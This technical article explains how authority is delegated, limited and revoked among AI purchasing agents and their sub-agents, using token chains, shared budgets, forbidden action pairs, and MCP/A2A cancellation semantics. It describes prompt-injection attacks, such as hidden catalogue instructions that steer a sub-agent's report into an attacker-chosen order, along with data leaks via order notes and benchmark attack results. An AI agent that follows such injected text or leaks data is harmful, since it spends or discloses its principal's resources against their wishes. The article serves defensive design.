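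A verifier can rely less on comparing each child token with its parent if it also tests every request against all the tokens in the chain. *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026), another individual draft, requires this test. If the main agent's token has a limit of $12,000 per order and A's token doesn't include an amount, the $12,000 limit still applies. Niyikiza's verifier would refuse such a chain because the child doesn't list the same arguments as its parent. Coetzee's verifier also compares each child with its parent, but if that comparison accepted a wider limit by mistake, the parent's limit would still block an order that exceeded it. The pattern error in the March version would have done no damage under this rule. But the service has to evaluate the limits of every agent in the chain for each request.

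### Narrowing offline or through a server

The usual alternative to offline narrowing is OAuth Token Exchange, a standard in which an agent sends its token to the authorization server and receives a narrower one. The server decides what to allow, so vendors don't need to examine a chain of tokens. But every delegation requires a round trip to the server. If the main agent starts ten sub-agents and each of them starts ten more, the server has to issue 110 tokens, and no agent can delegate while the server is down.

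Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, go further and store delegation in a graph that links users, agents and resources, instead of in the token. When A tries to open a file, an authorization service looks for a valid path from Dana through the main agent to A and the file. Each link can have conditions, such as expiry in ten seconds. Ibrahim and Li argue that a token's contents can't change after it is issued, whereas a change to the graph affects the next request.

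| | Holder narrows offline | Server issues each child token | Service consults a shared graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| To start a sub-agent | No contact with a server | One round trip | One new link in the graph |
| For each request | The service verifies the chain itself | The service verifies one token | One query to the graph |
| Record of unused grants | Only with the agent that made them | On the server | In the graph |
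| To withdraw A's access alone | Wait for expiry, or add a status check | Refuse the next token and wait for the last to expire | Remove one link |
| If the central service fails | Delegation continues until the root token expires | No new sub-agents | No requests |

Offline narrowing saves network delay but takes some processing and space. The vendor verifies one signature for each token and one for the call. Niyikiza estimates that each token takes 1 to 4 kilobytes. Many web servers accept only 4 to 8 kilobytes in the header that usually carries tokens, so even a chain of two may have to go in the request body.

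The company's server also doesn't track derived tokens, so Dana may not know that sub-agent A exists until A places an order, and the chain is then visible to the vendor. The chain proves which key signed each step but not which program or person controlled the key. It isn't encrypted, so if the root token allows orders of up to $30,000 and A's token allows $12,000, vendor 1 can read both figures, along with the names of any competitors on the list. Buyers normally keep this information from sellers. With Token Exchange, vendor 1 would see only A's own token, and the company would have a record of each sub-agent before that sub-agent made its first call.

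The offline approach is weakest at revocation. Niyikiza leaves the revocation of individual tokens outside the draft so that vendors can verify chains without contacting anyone. The draft recommends short lifetimes instead, with a root token that covers the whole task and a final token that covers a single call. Suppose Dana's company follows this advice, with a root token that expires at 17:00 and five-minute tokens for A, and Dana cancels the purchase at noon. A's token expires by 12:05, but the main agent can keep signing new ones until 17:00, and each will satisfy all six invariants. The short lifetimes limit what a thief could do with A's key, but they don't stop the main agent from passing on authority for five hours after Dana cancels.

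Limiting the root token to 15 minutes would end this by 12:15. But a child token can't last longer than its parent, so the main agent would have to fetch a new root token every 15 minutes and derive new tokens for A and B each time, which would remove most of the independence from the server.

As a compromise, Coetzee proposes letting a token include its position in a signed list of revoked tokens. The vendor checks that position in a recent copy it keeps of the list, so it doesn't contact anyone while an order is waiting. If the copy is missing or out of date, the vendor must refuse the order. A withdrawal takes effect once the vendor has a new copy, and the company can withdraw A's token without affecting B's.

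Macaroons let the holder add such a check even if the issuer never planned one. The main agent can add a caveat that requires A to attach a fresh proof from the company's approval service. The caveat contains a new key, encrypted once for the approval service and once for the vendor. If Dana still approves, the service uses the key to make a proof that expires after, say, a minute. The vendor verifies the proof with its copy of the key and needs no prior relationship with the approval service. After a cancellation, A gets no more proofs, so its authority ends within a minute. But A now needs new proofs all day, so an outage at the approval service would stop legitimate orders too.

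IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) keeps Token Exchange and adds tamper-evident records and real-time revocation, including cascade revocation, which withdraws a grant and everything derived from it. Offline narrowing is better suited to short tasks, unreliable connections and large numbers of sub-agents. For an all-day purchase that Dana might cancel, the company would probably do better with a central server, since three vendors and two sub-agents would put little load on it.

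### A human confirmation that a sub-agent can't drop

Limits on tools, values and time don't cover everything a principal may have required. Dana might let her agent compare prices unattended but insist on approving each order herself. If the main agent gave A the right to order from vendor 1 without approval, A would still be within the main agent's limits on vendors, amounts and hours, but the main agent would have bypassed Dana's approval requirement.

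Mandato, Racioppi's proxy system, prevents this by recording the level of human oversight in each grant. "Auto" means that a permitted call goes ahead, "confirm" means that a person must approve it first, and "forbid" means that the proxy blocks and logs it. Let Σ be the set of grants in a mandate, Γ its conditions and *V* its validity window. A sub-mandate, with primes, is valid only if

Σ′ ⊆ Σ, Γ′ ⊇ Γ and *V*′ ⊆ *V*,

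and if no grant has weaker oversight than before. The sub-mandate may have fewer grants and a shorter window but must keep all the conditions, because each condition is a further restriction. "Confirm" can't become "auto" anywhere down the chain.

When A tries to place an order, the proxy holds the call and shows a person the order and the part of the mandate that requires approval. This approval rule works because every call passes through the proxy, which checks each signature and each step of narrowing. Niyikiza's six invariants do not guarantee that such a rule will work. The June version leaves approvals to extensions, which would have to define how an approval requirement passes from parent to child.

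Approving every order takes up Dana's time. A and B can prepare orders at once, so she may face twice as many requests as with a single agent, and A has to wait whenever she is in a meeting. Frequent prompts also lead people to approve without reading, as Silverlock warned about permission requests in general. Dana could require approval only for orders above a certain amount, but she would have to decide this when she signs the mandate, since no agent can relax the requirement later.

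### When a sub-agent inherits everything

Some agent software doesn't grant sub-agents separate authority. The main agent starts the sub-agent as another conversation with the model, or as another process on the same machine, and the sub-agent uses the same tools and stored credentials. This sharing is easy on ordinary operating systems. On Unix, a program passes its environment variables, where developers often keep access tokens, to any program it starts unless its developer prevents it.

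Inheritance satisfies the attenuation rule because every set is a subset of itself. If the main agent starts A only to compare prices, A can also place orders with all three vendors. This doesn't exceed the authority Dana granted, but it is far more than A needs to compare prices. If a vendor's web page contains hostile instructions and A follows them, A can do as much damage as the main agent could.

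Signed tokens alone don't solve this, since Niyikiza's draft also allows a child token with exactly the same authority as its parent. The March version advised against such tokens, but the June version accepts them as a way to hand a task to another process with its own key. Requiring every child to have strictly less authority would be nearly useless, because the main agent could comply by making the child's token expire one second earlier. A verifier can't determine from the tokens how much authority a price comparison needs.

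A separate grant is useful even when it is no narrower than the main agent's. If sub-agent A has its own key and token, the vendor can tell it apart from the main agent in its records, and the company can withdraw A's access while sub-agent B continues. If A and B share the main agent's token, the vendor sees a single caller, and revoking that token stops all three.

Hiding tools from a sub-agent is a common half-measure. For example, the software might show A a search tool but not the ordering tool. This reduces mistakes but doesn't narrow A's authority. If A can also run commands on the machine, it may be able to read the shared token from a file and send an order to the vendor directly. To narrow A's authority, the company has to keep the main agent's credentials out of A's reach and give A a token that the vendor will accept only for A's subtask.

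Ibrahim and Li ask whether an agent should inherit all of its user's permissions or whether there should be different types of delegation. Inheritance is practical because a company can reuse the access rules it already has for employees, while narrowing requires someone to predict what a sub-agent will need for every subtask. If the main agent gives A a token for vendor 1 and that vendor has only five laptops in stock, A has to request more authority before it can buy the other three. The coding agents in PORTICO's tests had the same problem, and most of their runs failed when they couldn't request extra files. A system that narrows authority therefore also needs a quick way to extend it, within what the principal approved, or developers will be tempted to let every sub-agent inherit everything.

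Narrowing also applies to each chain separately. Niyikiza's draft, for example, doesn't limit the number or sequence of calls that a token permits, so a limit of $12,000 per order doesn't stop A from placing a second order for $12,000.

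## When every sub-agent stays within its limits and the total does not

Suppose Dana's agent tells sub-agent A to order from vendor 1 and sub-agent B to order from vendor 2. It gives each sub-agent a token with a total limit of $30,000, and each vendor keeps a running total of the orders it accepts. Both tokens satisfy the attenuation rule because neither limit exceeds the main agent's own $30,000. But A and B can each spend the full amount, and the company would then owe $60,000, twice what Dana approved.

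The subset rule compares each sub-agent's limit with its parent's but doesn't add the sub-agents' limits together. If a parent with limit *L* gives *n* sub-agents the same limit, they can spend *nL* in total, so ten sub-agents with $30,000 limits could spend $300,000. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that agents that check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. If nothing has been spent from a budget of 10, two agents can each validly spend 6, for a total of 12. Stricter checks by either vendor wouldn't help, because neither has the other's spending figures.

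Some token formats are designed not to track total spending. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agent identity and delegation, the budget in a token is a ceiling for that token, not a running balance. The verifier checks only that the figure isn't negative, and the software that runs the agents has to add up the spending.

### Splitting the budget

The main agent can restore the total by dividing it. Its own spending, *c*, plus the budgets it hands out must not exceed its own budget, *B*:

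*c* + *B*₁ + *B*₂ + … + *B*ₙ ≤ *B*.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this rule keeps a whole tree of agents within the first agent's budget. An agent without sub-agents spends at most its own budget. A parent and its sub-agents together therefore spend at most the parent's own costs plus the sub-agents' budgets, and the rule keeps that sum within the parent's budget. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the first agent.

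With $15,000 each, A and B can't spend more than $30,000 together. But suppose A finds 12 suitable laptops for $18,000 and B needs only $9,000 for six. The $27,000 total is within Dana's limit, yet vendor 1 refuses A's order while $6,000 of B's share goes unused. Changing the split afterwards is risky if the vendors check tokens offline. B's $15,000 token stays valid until it expires, so replacing A's token with an $18,000 one would raise the combined limit to $33,000.

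### Reserving money from a shared balance

A shared balance keeps the total at $30,000 and still allows A's order. The company's server holds one balance for the whole purchase, and the vendors accept an order only with a reservation from that server. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe such a design. For A's order it would work like this:

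1. A asks the server to reserve $18,000, the most the order could cost.
2. The server checks the balance and subtracts the amount in one transaction, leaving $12,000. If B asks for $15,000 at the same moment, the server handles one request first and refuses the other.
3. The server signs a single-use reservation for the order, as in Santos-Grueiro's design, and includes the maximum charge.
4. Vendor 1 verifies the reservation, accepts the order and reports the final price. If the order cost $17,400, the server returns $600 to the balance.

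*Matoi* (2026) likewise requires a protocol to state which actions share a budget and in what order they count against it.

The difficult case is a lost reply. Suppose A's order and B's $9,000 order have both gone out, and vendor 1's confirmation never arrives. If the server assumes after a minute that A's order failed and returns the $18,000, B can spend it. A's order may then turn out to have gone through, bringing the total to $45,000. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money out of use until the vendor supplies proof that the order succeeded or that it can no longer take effect. At every moment,

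available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + forfeited = issued.

"In transit" is money on its way from one agent to another, and "quarantined" is money for orders whose outcome is unknown. Here, $3,000 is available, $18,000 is quarantined and $9,000 is spent, for a total of $30,000. The drawback is that a failed order can tie up $18,000 until vendor 1 answers. If vendor 1 never answers, the server can write the money off as forfeited but can't reuse it, and Dana has to approve more money.

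Zhu and Wang tested the design with model-checking software and by crashing two processes at chosen points. The design stayed within the budget in every schedule they tried, and the tests caught a deliberately faulty version that refunded money after a timeout. They didn't test it in a production system.

They also prove that money can't stay both shared and spendable when agents lose contact. If A can't reach the server, it can't tell whether B has already spent the last $5,000. If a rule lets A spend the money anyway, the agents will overspend whenever B has already spent it. While disconnected, A can safely spend only money set aside for it in advance. A company could combine the approaches, for example by reserving $9,000 for each sub-agent and keeping $12,000 in a shared balance.

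| Arrangement | Most A and B can spend together | A's $18,000 order when B needs $9,000 | When the server is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 limit each | $60,000 | Accepted | Each can spend up to $30,000 |
| Fixed $15,000 each | $30,000 | Refused | Each can spend up to $15,000 |
| Shared balance of $30,000 | $30,000 | Accepted | Neither can order |
| $9,000 each and $12,000 shared | $30,000 | Accepted | Each can spend up to $9,000 |

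### Showing agents the total

A simpler idea is to show A and B the running total and rely on them to stop. Heng tested this on a programming task that allowed a team of agents 20 commands in total. All the agents used GPT-6 Sol, and Heng ran each arrangement five times. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit every time, using 57 to 72 commands. Showing them the live count cut the median from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still went over. When the software refused the 21st command, every run stopped at 20. Fixed shares of 14 and 6 commands also prevented overruns.

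Enforcement didn't reduce the teams' average progress on the task, though a modest loss could easily go undetected in five runs. Fixed shares produced better results than the shared count, but Heng had also removed a sign-off requirement from those runs, so the fixed shares may not be the cause.

In an earlier set of 27 runs, a budget guard made no difference because it counted entries in an internal ledger instead of commands. Dana's company could make a similar mistake by tracking only dollars. A and B could then buy 25 laptops at $1,100 each for a total of $27,500, which is within the spending limit but five laptops too many.

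### Repeating a permitted call

Some authority grows through repetition even when no money is spent. Suppose A may look up an employee's delivery address, one person per call. A needs only sixteen calls to ship the new laptops, but with 5,000 it would copy the company's staff directory, and each call would pass the same check. Niyikiza leaves such behaviour to rate limits, logs and monitoring.

A limit of 16 lookups would fit this purchase, but A and B have to share the count, or they could make 32 between them. Every lookup then has to update a central record. A limit can also interrupt legitimate work, for instance if three employees have moved and A needs to check their addresses again.

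Counting calls doesn't limit what each call contains. A manipulated agent could put an employee's salary in the delivery note of a valid order. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of messages can't prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can see. The paper therefore recommends adding content checks and explicit rules for releasing data, so someone has to decide what each vendor may learn.

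### Permitted steps that cause harm together

An agent might need to read the company's confidential hardware budget and to email a vendor. If it emails the budget to the vendor, the vendor learns how much the company is prepared to pay, even though both steps were permitted. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gateway that compares each proposed action with what the agents have already done in the session.

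The policy lists pairs of action types that may not both occur, such as reading confidential data and sending a message outside the company. Each scope consists of resources *R*, action types *A*, data classes *D* and forbidden pairs *X*. When one agent passes authority to another, the gateway combines the parent's scope with the one for the child's role:

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

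A sub-agent's permissions can only be narrowed, and forbidden pairs of actions can be added but not removed. The gateway keeps the history of actions outside the model, so no agent can erase it. If reading the budget and emailing a vendor are a forbidden pair, agent B can't email a vendor once agent A has read the budget. The gateway must check actions one at a time, because otherwise it could check both actions against an empty history and allow them.

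The order of the two actions in a pair doesn't matter. Once B has emailed a vendor for a quote, A can't read the budget for the rest of the session, unless the task declared at the start expressly allows both. An agent might get around a forbidden pair with an extra step, by copying the budget into an ordinary file and then sending that file to a colleague. Muruaga handles this by forbidding certain sequences of three or more actions.

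He proves that if every forbidden outcome requires a pair on the list, no permitted series of actions can cause one. The proof assumes the list includes every necessary pair, and his tests show what happens when one is missing.

| Attacks | Succeeded without the gateway | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, data theft with one pair missing from the list | 100% | 39.9% |
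| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

InjecAgent and AgentDojo are public collections of attacks on agents. For InjecAgent, Muruaga used no live model and checked whether the gateway would block each attack given the preceding steps. The direct-harm attacks that got through needed only one permitted action, so a list of pairs couldn't stop them. For AgentDojo, he inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate tool call, in 609 combinations of task and attack. This tests the gateway regardless of whether the attack would have fooled the model. Attacks on data and records were blocked mainly by another check, which compares each action with the task declared at the start.

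The gateway also blocked useful work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of task and attack, task completion was 13.9 percentage points lower when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and 8.6 points lower when a simulated person could approve those actions. The checks took negligible computing time, with 99% finishing within 0.24 milliseconds on an idle laptop, excluding network delays.

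These results are weaker evidence for remembering earlier steps than they first appear. Muruaga also ran Progent, which applies hand-written rules to individual tool calls, and it too stopped every attack in the domains he could compare, with similar task completion. Carefully written rules for single calls may therefore be enough for these benchmarks. The inserted attacks also didn't adapt to refusals, and his gateway's memory ends with the session, so it doesn't stop an agent that reads the budget in one session and emails it in the next.

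Muruaga also proves that the damage an agent can do never increases when it delegates, because each child inherits its parent's limits and the amount already used. The proof follows a single chain of delegation, such as Dana to the main agent to A. Suppose the main agent has spent $6,000 and then starts A and B. Each could inherit the remaining $24,000 without exceeding its parent's limit, but together they could spend $48,000. To prevent this, A and B must draw on the same record of spending.

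*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) uses a broader rule that doesn't need a list of pairs. No session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to affect the outside world. Sub-agents inherit the session's history, and withdrawing a permission doesn't erase that history. Applied strictly, the rule would stop Dana's purchase, because the agent reads vendors' web pages, handles employees' home addresses and places orders. The company could avoid this by having the laptops delivered to its office and keeping the addresses out of the session. The rule also can't track data after an agent passes it to an unrelated party.

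### Several narrow grants held by one agent

Suppose Dana authorises an agent to order laptops, and the finance director authorises the same agent to approve invoices of up to $30,000. The agent can now place an order and approve the bill for it. Companies often avoid this combination by giving the two jobs to different people. Neither grant breaks the attenuation rule, since the agent received each directly from someone entitled to give it. Bucci and colleagues argue that this kind of failure happens because nothing checks all of an agent's grants together when it acts.

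The company could keep a register of live grants and forbidden combinations that services would check before important actions. This adds a lookup, and the register would miss grants from other companies. Using a separate agent for each grant is simpler, but the agents could still coordinate if they can exchange messages.

Combining grants can also count the same money twice. If A and B each pass sub-agent C a claim on the same $5,000, C might appear to have $10,000. Zhu and Wang prevent this by tracing every claim to a distinct part of the original budget, so C can spend only $5,000.

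### Delegates that nobody approved

Dana approved two sub-agents. Suppose the main agent also sends a shortlist of laptops and the employees' addresses to an online comparison service that runs its own agent. Bucci and colleagues call such a service a "shadow delegate", meaning a tool or process that acts for the principal without the principal's agreement. The service can't exceed the main agent's authority, so attenuation still holds. But the company's log may show only the main agent's activity, and a limit of two sub-agents won't help if the software treats the service as an ordinary tool.

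Zhou and Zhang treat using an outside service as a separate authorization decision. The company could enforce this by allowing connections only to approved services. It could also run local tools in confined processes that can't read the agent's credentials. The agent would then have to wait for approval before using a new tool, even a harmless one.

The company's own controls can't prevent an approved service from handing the work to another agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. Dana's company would need an agreement with the service about who may receive the data, and a way to check that the service keeps to it.

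### When a sub-agent's answer directs its parent

The limits described so far restrict what the main agent passes down to A, but A also sends text back to the main agent. Suppose A may only search vendor 1's catalogue. A catalogue page contains hidden instructions, and A reports that vendor 1 has the best offer and that the main agent should order 20 laptops at $1,490 each immediately. The main agent places the order for $29,800. A has made only permitted searches. The order is within the main agent's limits on time, vendor, quantity and price, but whoever wrote the hidden instructions has decided how Dana's company spends the money.

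This is a form of the confused deputy, a problem that Hardy described in 1988. As Niyikiza explains it, a program combines a target chosen by someone else with its own standing rights, and does something the other party couldn't do directly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who has no access to the personnel database and asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The agent has access for administrative work and answers. If **R** is the set of permitted accesses, the failure occurs when

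(user, database) ∉ **R** but (agent, database) ∈ **R**.

The agent should have acted with the employee's permissions instead of its own.

In March, Niyikiza claimed that attenuated tokens prevent the problem, because a sub-agent has only the authority in its token: "There is no ambient authority to confuse." Ambient authority means rights that a program can use regardless of the request. The claim holds for the salary request if the agent has no database access of its own and must use a token from the employee. The employee can't provide a token for other people's salaries, so the database rejects the request.

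The claim fails for the laptop order because A's narrow token limits only A's searches. A sends no token with its answer, and the main agent orders under its own token, which covers three vendors and $30,000. In June, Niyikiza replaced the claim with a weaker one. He now accepts that hostile text or a tool's output can choose the target, and that someone can still steer an agent within its token's scope. He recommends making the final token as narrow as the task allows.

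Narrowing the token helps only if the limits don't come from the hostile text. The company could set a maximum price of $1,400 per laptop before A starts searching, and vendor 1 would then refuse this order. But the company can't specify the vendor and model in advance, because finding them is A's job.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists confused deputies and sub-agents with too much authority as separate threats. Muruaga's results also show that steered actions are hard to recognise. Of the 18 attacks that got past his gateway in AgentDojo, 14 used the same kind of action as the user's real task, such as creating a calendar event. Similarly, a laptop order chosen by an attacker is the same kind of action as the order the user wanted.

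### Checking an answer and tracing its origin

Before acting on A's answer, the main agent's software can check it against sources that A doesn't control, such as the vendor's ordering service for the price and the staff directory for the delivery address. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from a source that has the right to approve one. A's report can supply facts about laptops, but it can't authorise a higher price or a new address.

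The remedy for the salary request, using only the requester's permissions, doesn't work here because A has no right to order anything, so none of its recommendations could lead to a purchase. Independent checks avoid this problem, but they repeat some of A's work and can't confirm a judgment such as which laptop offers the best value. If that judgment matters, Dana has to review the choice herself.

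Another defence is to record where each value came from. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, which checks the origin of sensitive values in a tool call. Dana's company could take the laptop model from A's report but require the delivery address to come from the staff directory. A proxy would then refuse an address from a vendor's web page even if the main agent's model had accepted it.

It is hard to track where information came from once a language model has read it, because the model's output doesn't identify which input produced each word. A cautious system therefore has to treat everything the model writes after reading A's report as possibly influenced by that report. The system would refuse even the correct address if the model had copied it out, so the software has to insert the address directly from the directory.

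Muruaga considers it infeasible to track individual values through such models, so he tracks types of action instead. He compared his gateway with a simulation of a simpler data tracker, which marks a session as sensitive after it reads sensitive data and then blocks outgoing messages. In InjecAgent, 1.7% of data-theft attacks got past the simulated tracker and none got past the gateway. In another set of 400 attacks, 60% got past the tracker and 15% got past the gateway. The simulation omitted the detailed record of data movements that a full tracker keeps, so these figures probably understate how well tracking can work.

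CaMeL, a system that Muruaga also discusses, separates the sequence of actions from the data that passes through them, so hostile text in the data can't add a step. This also makes the system less flexible. If A reports that all three vendors have sold out, the main agent can't add a fourth vendor to a plan fixed before the search and has to return to Dana.

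## How a session is ended and what keeps running

At noon Dana decides to stop the purchasing agent and its two sub-agents. She could log out, press the cancel button in the agent's window, or ask an administrator to kill the agent's process. The company could also revoke the agent's token, or revoke her mandate and everything derived from it. People call all of these "ending the session", but each sends a different message to a different machine, and a reply of "success" means something different for each.

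| Act | Who sends it to whom | What a success reply establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging out | Dana's browser, to the company's sign-in service | Dana has to sign in again | The agent, with all its tokens |
| Cancelling a task | The agent's program, to a tool server or another agent | Often only that the message arrived | The task |
| Killing a process | An administrator, to the operating system of one machine | The system has sent the signal | Programs that the process started, and work on other machines |
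| Revoking a token | The agent's program, to the authorization server | The server doesn't honour that token | Use of the token at vendors that check it locally |
| Revoking a mandate with its children | Dana or an administrator, to the service that keeps the mandate | The service has marked the mandate and its children as revoked | Sessions that the news hasn't reached |

### Logging out and killing the process

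Logging out ends a login session, the record that keeps Dana's browser signed in. The agent runs on a server and holds its own tokens, so it can keep ordering laptops after she logs out. The logout rules in OpenID Connect, a widely used sign-in standard, allow for this. A service that is notified of a logout should revoke the refresh tokens tied to that login, but it should normally keep any it issued for offline access, which an agent needs to work while its user is away.

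Killing the process acts on the machine where the agent runs, but it may not stop everything the agent started. On Unix, the "kill" command sends a signal to a process, and success means only that the system has sent the signal. A program can ignore the default signal but not the strongest one, and even the strongest doesn't stop other programs that the process started. If sub-agent A runs as a separate process, the system gives it a new parent and it keeps running with whatever token it holds.

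An administrator can avoid this by running the agent and everything it starts in one container, then stopping the container. This taklittle effort, but it doesn't affect a sub-agent on another machine or an order already sent. Stopping the container also ends the program that was waiting for the result. If vendor 1 accepts an order a second later, no program will receive the confirmation, and the company may not learn of the order until the laptops arrive.

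### Cancelling a tool call

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for messages between an agent's program (the client) and a tool server. MCP's current rules, in *Cancellation* (2026), give two ways to cancel a call. If the server is a local program that exchanges text directly with the client, the client sends it a notice with the request's number. If the client reaches the server over the web, it closes the connection on which it is waiting for the answer, and the server must treat that as a cancellation.

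With either method, the server should stop the work, but it may ignore the cancellation if the work has finished or can't be cancelled. The client receives no response whether or not the work stops, so it can't determine if vendor 1 has an order.

The client should ignore any answer to the cancelled call that arrives late. This makes sense for a search, but after a purchase the late answer may be the only notice the agent gets that the company now owes $5,600. Over the web, the client has already closed the connection that would have carried that answer. A careful developer would therefore have the program look up the order with the vendor after cancelling, though this takes another call and some code for each vendor.

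### Cancelling a task that runs in the background

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an MCP extension for long jobs. The server answers a call at once with a task number, which the client uses to ask for progress. Because the original call is over, the client can't cancel the job by closing that connection and has to send a separate cancel request.

Under the extension, the server must acknowledge this request with an empty reply, but it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" and later as "completed". The client can check the task's status until it reaches a final state, but the extension also lets it delete everything it has stored about the task as soon as it sends the cancel request. A client that does this follows the protocol but gets no confirmation of whether the order went through.

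The July 2026 revision of MCP also removed sessions from the protocol, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument. Removing sessions lets a company spread requests over several servers without a shared session store, according to Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026). But a departing client no longer has a protocol session to close, so each server has to decide when its handles stop working.

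The command for listing tasks has also been removed, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP. If the agent's program crashes and loses its task numbers, it can't ask the server what it left running. The Tasks extension advises clients to save the numbers where they will survive a crash. That helps only if somebody restarts the program, or reads the saved numbers and cancels the tasks by hand.

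The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give a task to another, which may belong to a different company. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents that a cancel request returns the task, so the client can read its state. The specification's error list, which General Intelligence Systems reproduces, includes an error for tasks the agent can't cancel in their current state. One client library's documentation, pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, warns that cancellation may fail because the task has finished or doesn't support it.

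Even a state of "cancelled" is only the other agent's report about its own task. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* states that if an agent supports cancellation, the client should expect no further updates on the task. The lack of updates doesn't show that a third agent, working for the second, has also stopped. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents can collaborate without revealing their plans or how their tools work. This makes it easier for companies to connect their agents, but it also means Dana's company can't see what else it needs to cancel.

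### Revoking a token

RFC 7009 is an OAuth standard for revoking tokens. The client identifies itself and sends the token to the authorization server, which replies with HTTP status 200 (success). The server sends the same reply if it doesn't recognise the token, because a token it doesn't recognise is already unusable. A program that accidentally cuts off the token's last character therefore gets a success reply while the real token stays valid.

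The effect of a revocation also depends on which token the program sends. If it sends the refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, provided it can revoke access tokens. If the program sends only the access token, the server may leave the refresh token in place, and the agent can use it to obtain a new access token seconds later. In either case, a vendor that checks tokens locally isn't notified and continues to accept an access token until it expires.

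Sub-agent A may keep its access after the company revokes the main agent's token. The company's server could issue A's narrower token through OAuth Token Exchange, which doesn't tie that token's lifetime to the main agent's token, which was exchanged for it. Whether revoking one affects the other is up to each deployment. If A's token expires at noon tomorrow, the company can revoke the main agent's token, receive a correct success reply, and still leave A able to order until then. Making A's token expire no later than the main agent's limits this, but ending A's access immediately requires the server to record which tokens were issued from which.

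RFC 7009 is designed for a client to revoke its own token. An agent that has crashed or is controlled by an attacker won't send the revocation request, so the company also needs a command that lets an administrator revoke the token on the server.

### Sending news of a revocation

The company can send a message to vendors that check tokens locally. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how one organisation sends signed security events to another. A companion specification, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, includes an event for a revoked session. The vendor's acknowledgement shows that it received a valid message. The vendor then decides what to do about the agent's token, unless a contract or another standard specifies this.

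The event was designed for people's login sessions, but an agent's session can end halfway through a purchase. Sato (2026), in *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems*, a draft from September, therefore adds fields that give the reason for the revocation, the depth of the mandate in the delegation tree, whether the agent has taken any irreversible actions since its last safe stopping point, and whether there is a way to reverse the work. A recipient could then tell an agent that was comparing prices from one that had just placed an order. Sato requires the system to log each event but only recommends sending it to the outside receiver, so a system can comply without notifying the vendors.

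### Revoking a mandate with its children

Sato separates withdrawing authority from stopping the programs that hold it. In his draft, people and agents issue the mandates, while a central component checks each new one against its parent and keeps a tree of which mandate came from which. If Dana revokes the main agent's mandate and asks for a cascade, this happens:

1. The component finds every mandate below the main agent's in the tree, including those of any agents that A and B have started.
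2. It adds all of them to a list of revoked mandates in one indivisible step, so A's mandate can't stay valid for a moment after its parent's has gone.
3. It sends a stop signal to every running session. Within one network region, this should take no more than 30 seconds.
4. If a session doesn't confirm in time, the component treats its state as unknown and alerts a person.
5. For each session it stops, the component records whether the work ended cleanly, partway through or in an unknown state.

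A success reply after step 2 is accurate, but A may still be running. Sato accepts that the component can't stop an agent it can't reach, and that an agent could finish an irreversible action before the signal arrives. He therefore requires the component to check the list in the same step that commits an irreversible action. This is Santos-Grueiro's commit-time check applied inside Sato's system. It doesn't cover an order that a vendor writes to its own database without checking the list.

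The last step determines how much work a cancellation causes. A session ends cleanly if it has taken no irreversible action since its last natural breakpoint, a point at which nothing is half done. For Dana's agent, that might be just after it records a confirmed order. If the signal arrives after A has sent an order but before it has recorded the answer, the component halts A, and a person has to review the purchase before any agent can touch the affected records. The same happens if the state is unknown. If developers declare no breakpoints, every unfinished session they revoke needs a review.

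The effect on sub-agents depends on why the component revoked the session.

| Reason for revocation | What happens to sub-agents |
|---|---|
| The agent broke a basic prohibition, left its scope or reached a limit on irreversible actions | The component revokes all of them |
| Someone may have compromised the agent or its credential | The component revokes all of them |
| The agent didn't respond to a signal | Those that respond continue until the component has checked their authority |
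| Planned rotation or maintenance | They continue under their own mandates |
| An operator's decision | The operator chooses between this mandate alone and all its descendants |
| Agents are blocking one another | The component suspends every agent involved, and revokes them if nobody resolves the block in time |

If a purchase is cancelled and an administrator stops Dana's agent but chooses "this mandate only", A and B keep valid mandates for that purchase. The component behaves as the draft specifies. The option is useful when a company wants to replace a faulty main agent without losing its sub-agents' work, so removing it would have a drawback too, but it is the wrong choice for a cancelled purchase. The software could ask why the agent is being stopped and select the full cascade itself if the purchase has been cancelled.

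Orphaned sub-agents can also be awkward to shut down. Sato's draft lets a company group several agents and their records into a cluster. If the coordinating agent loses its mandate while others are still working, there may be no agent with the right to dissolve the cluster. A person then has to do it, but the draft leaves the command for that to a later document.

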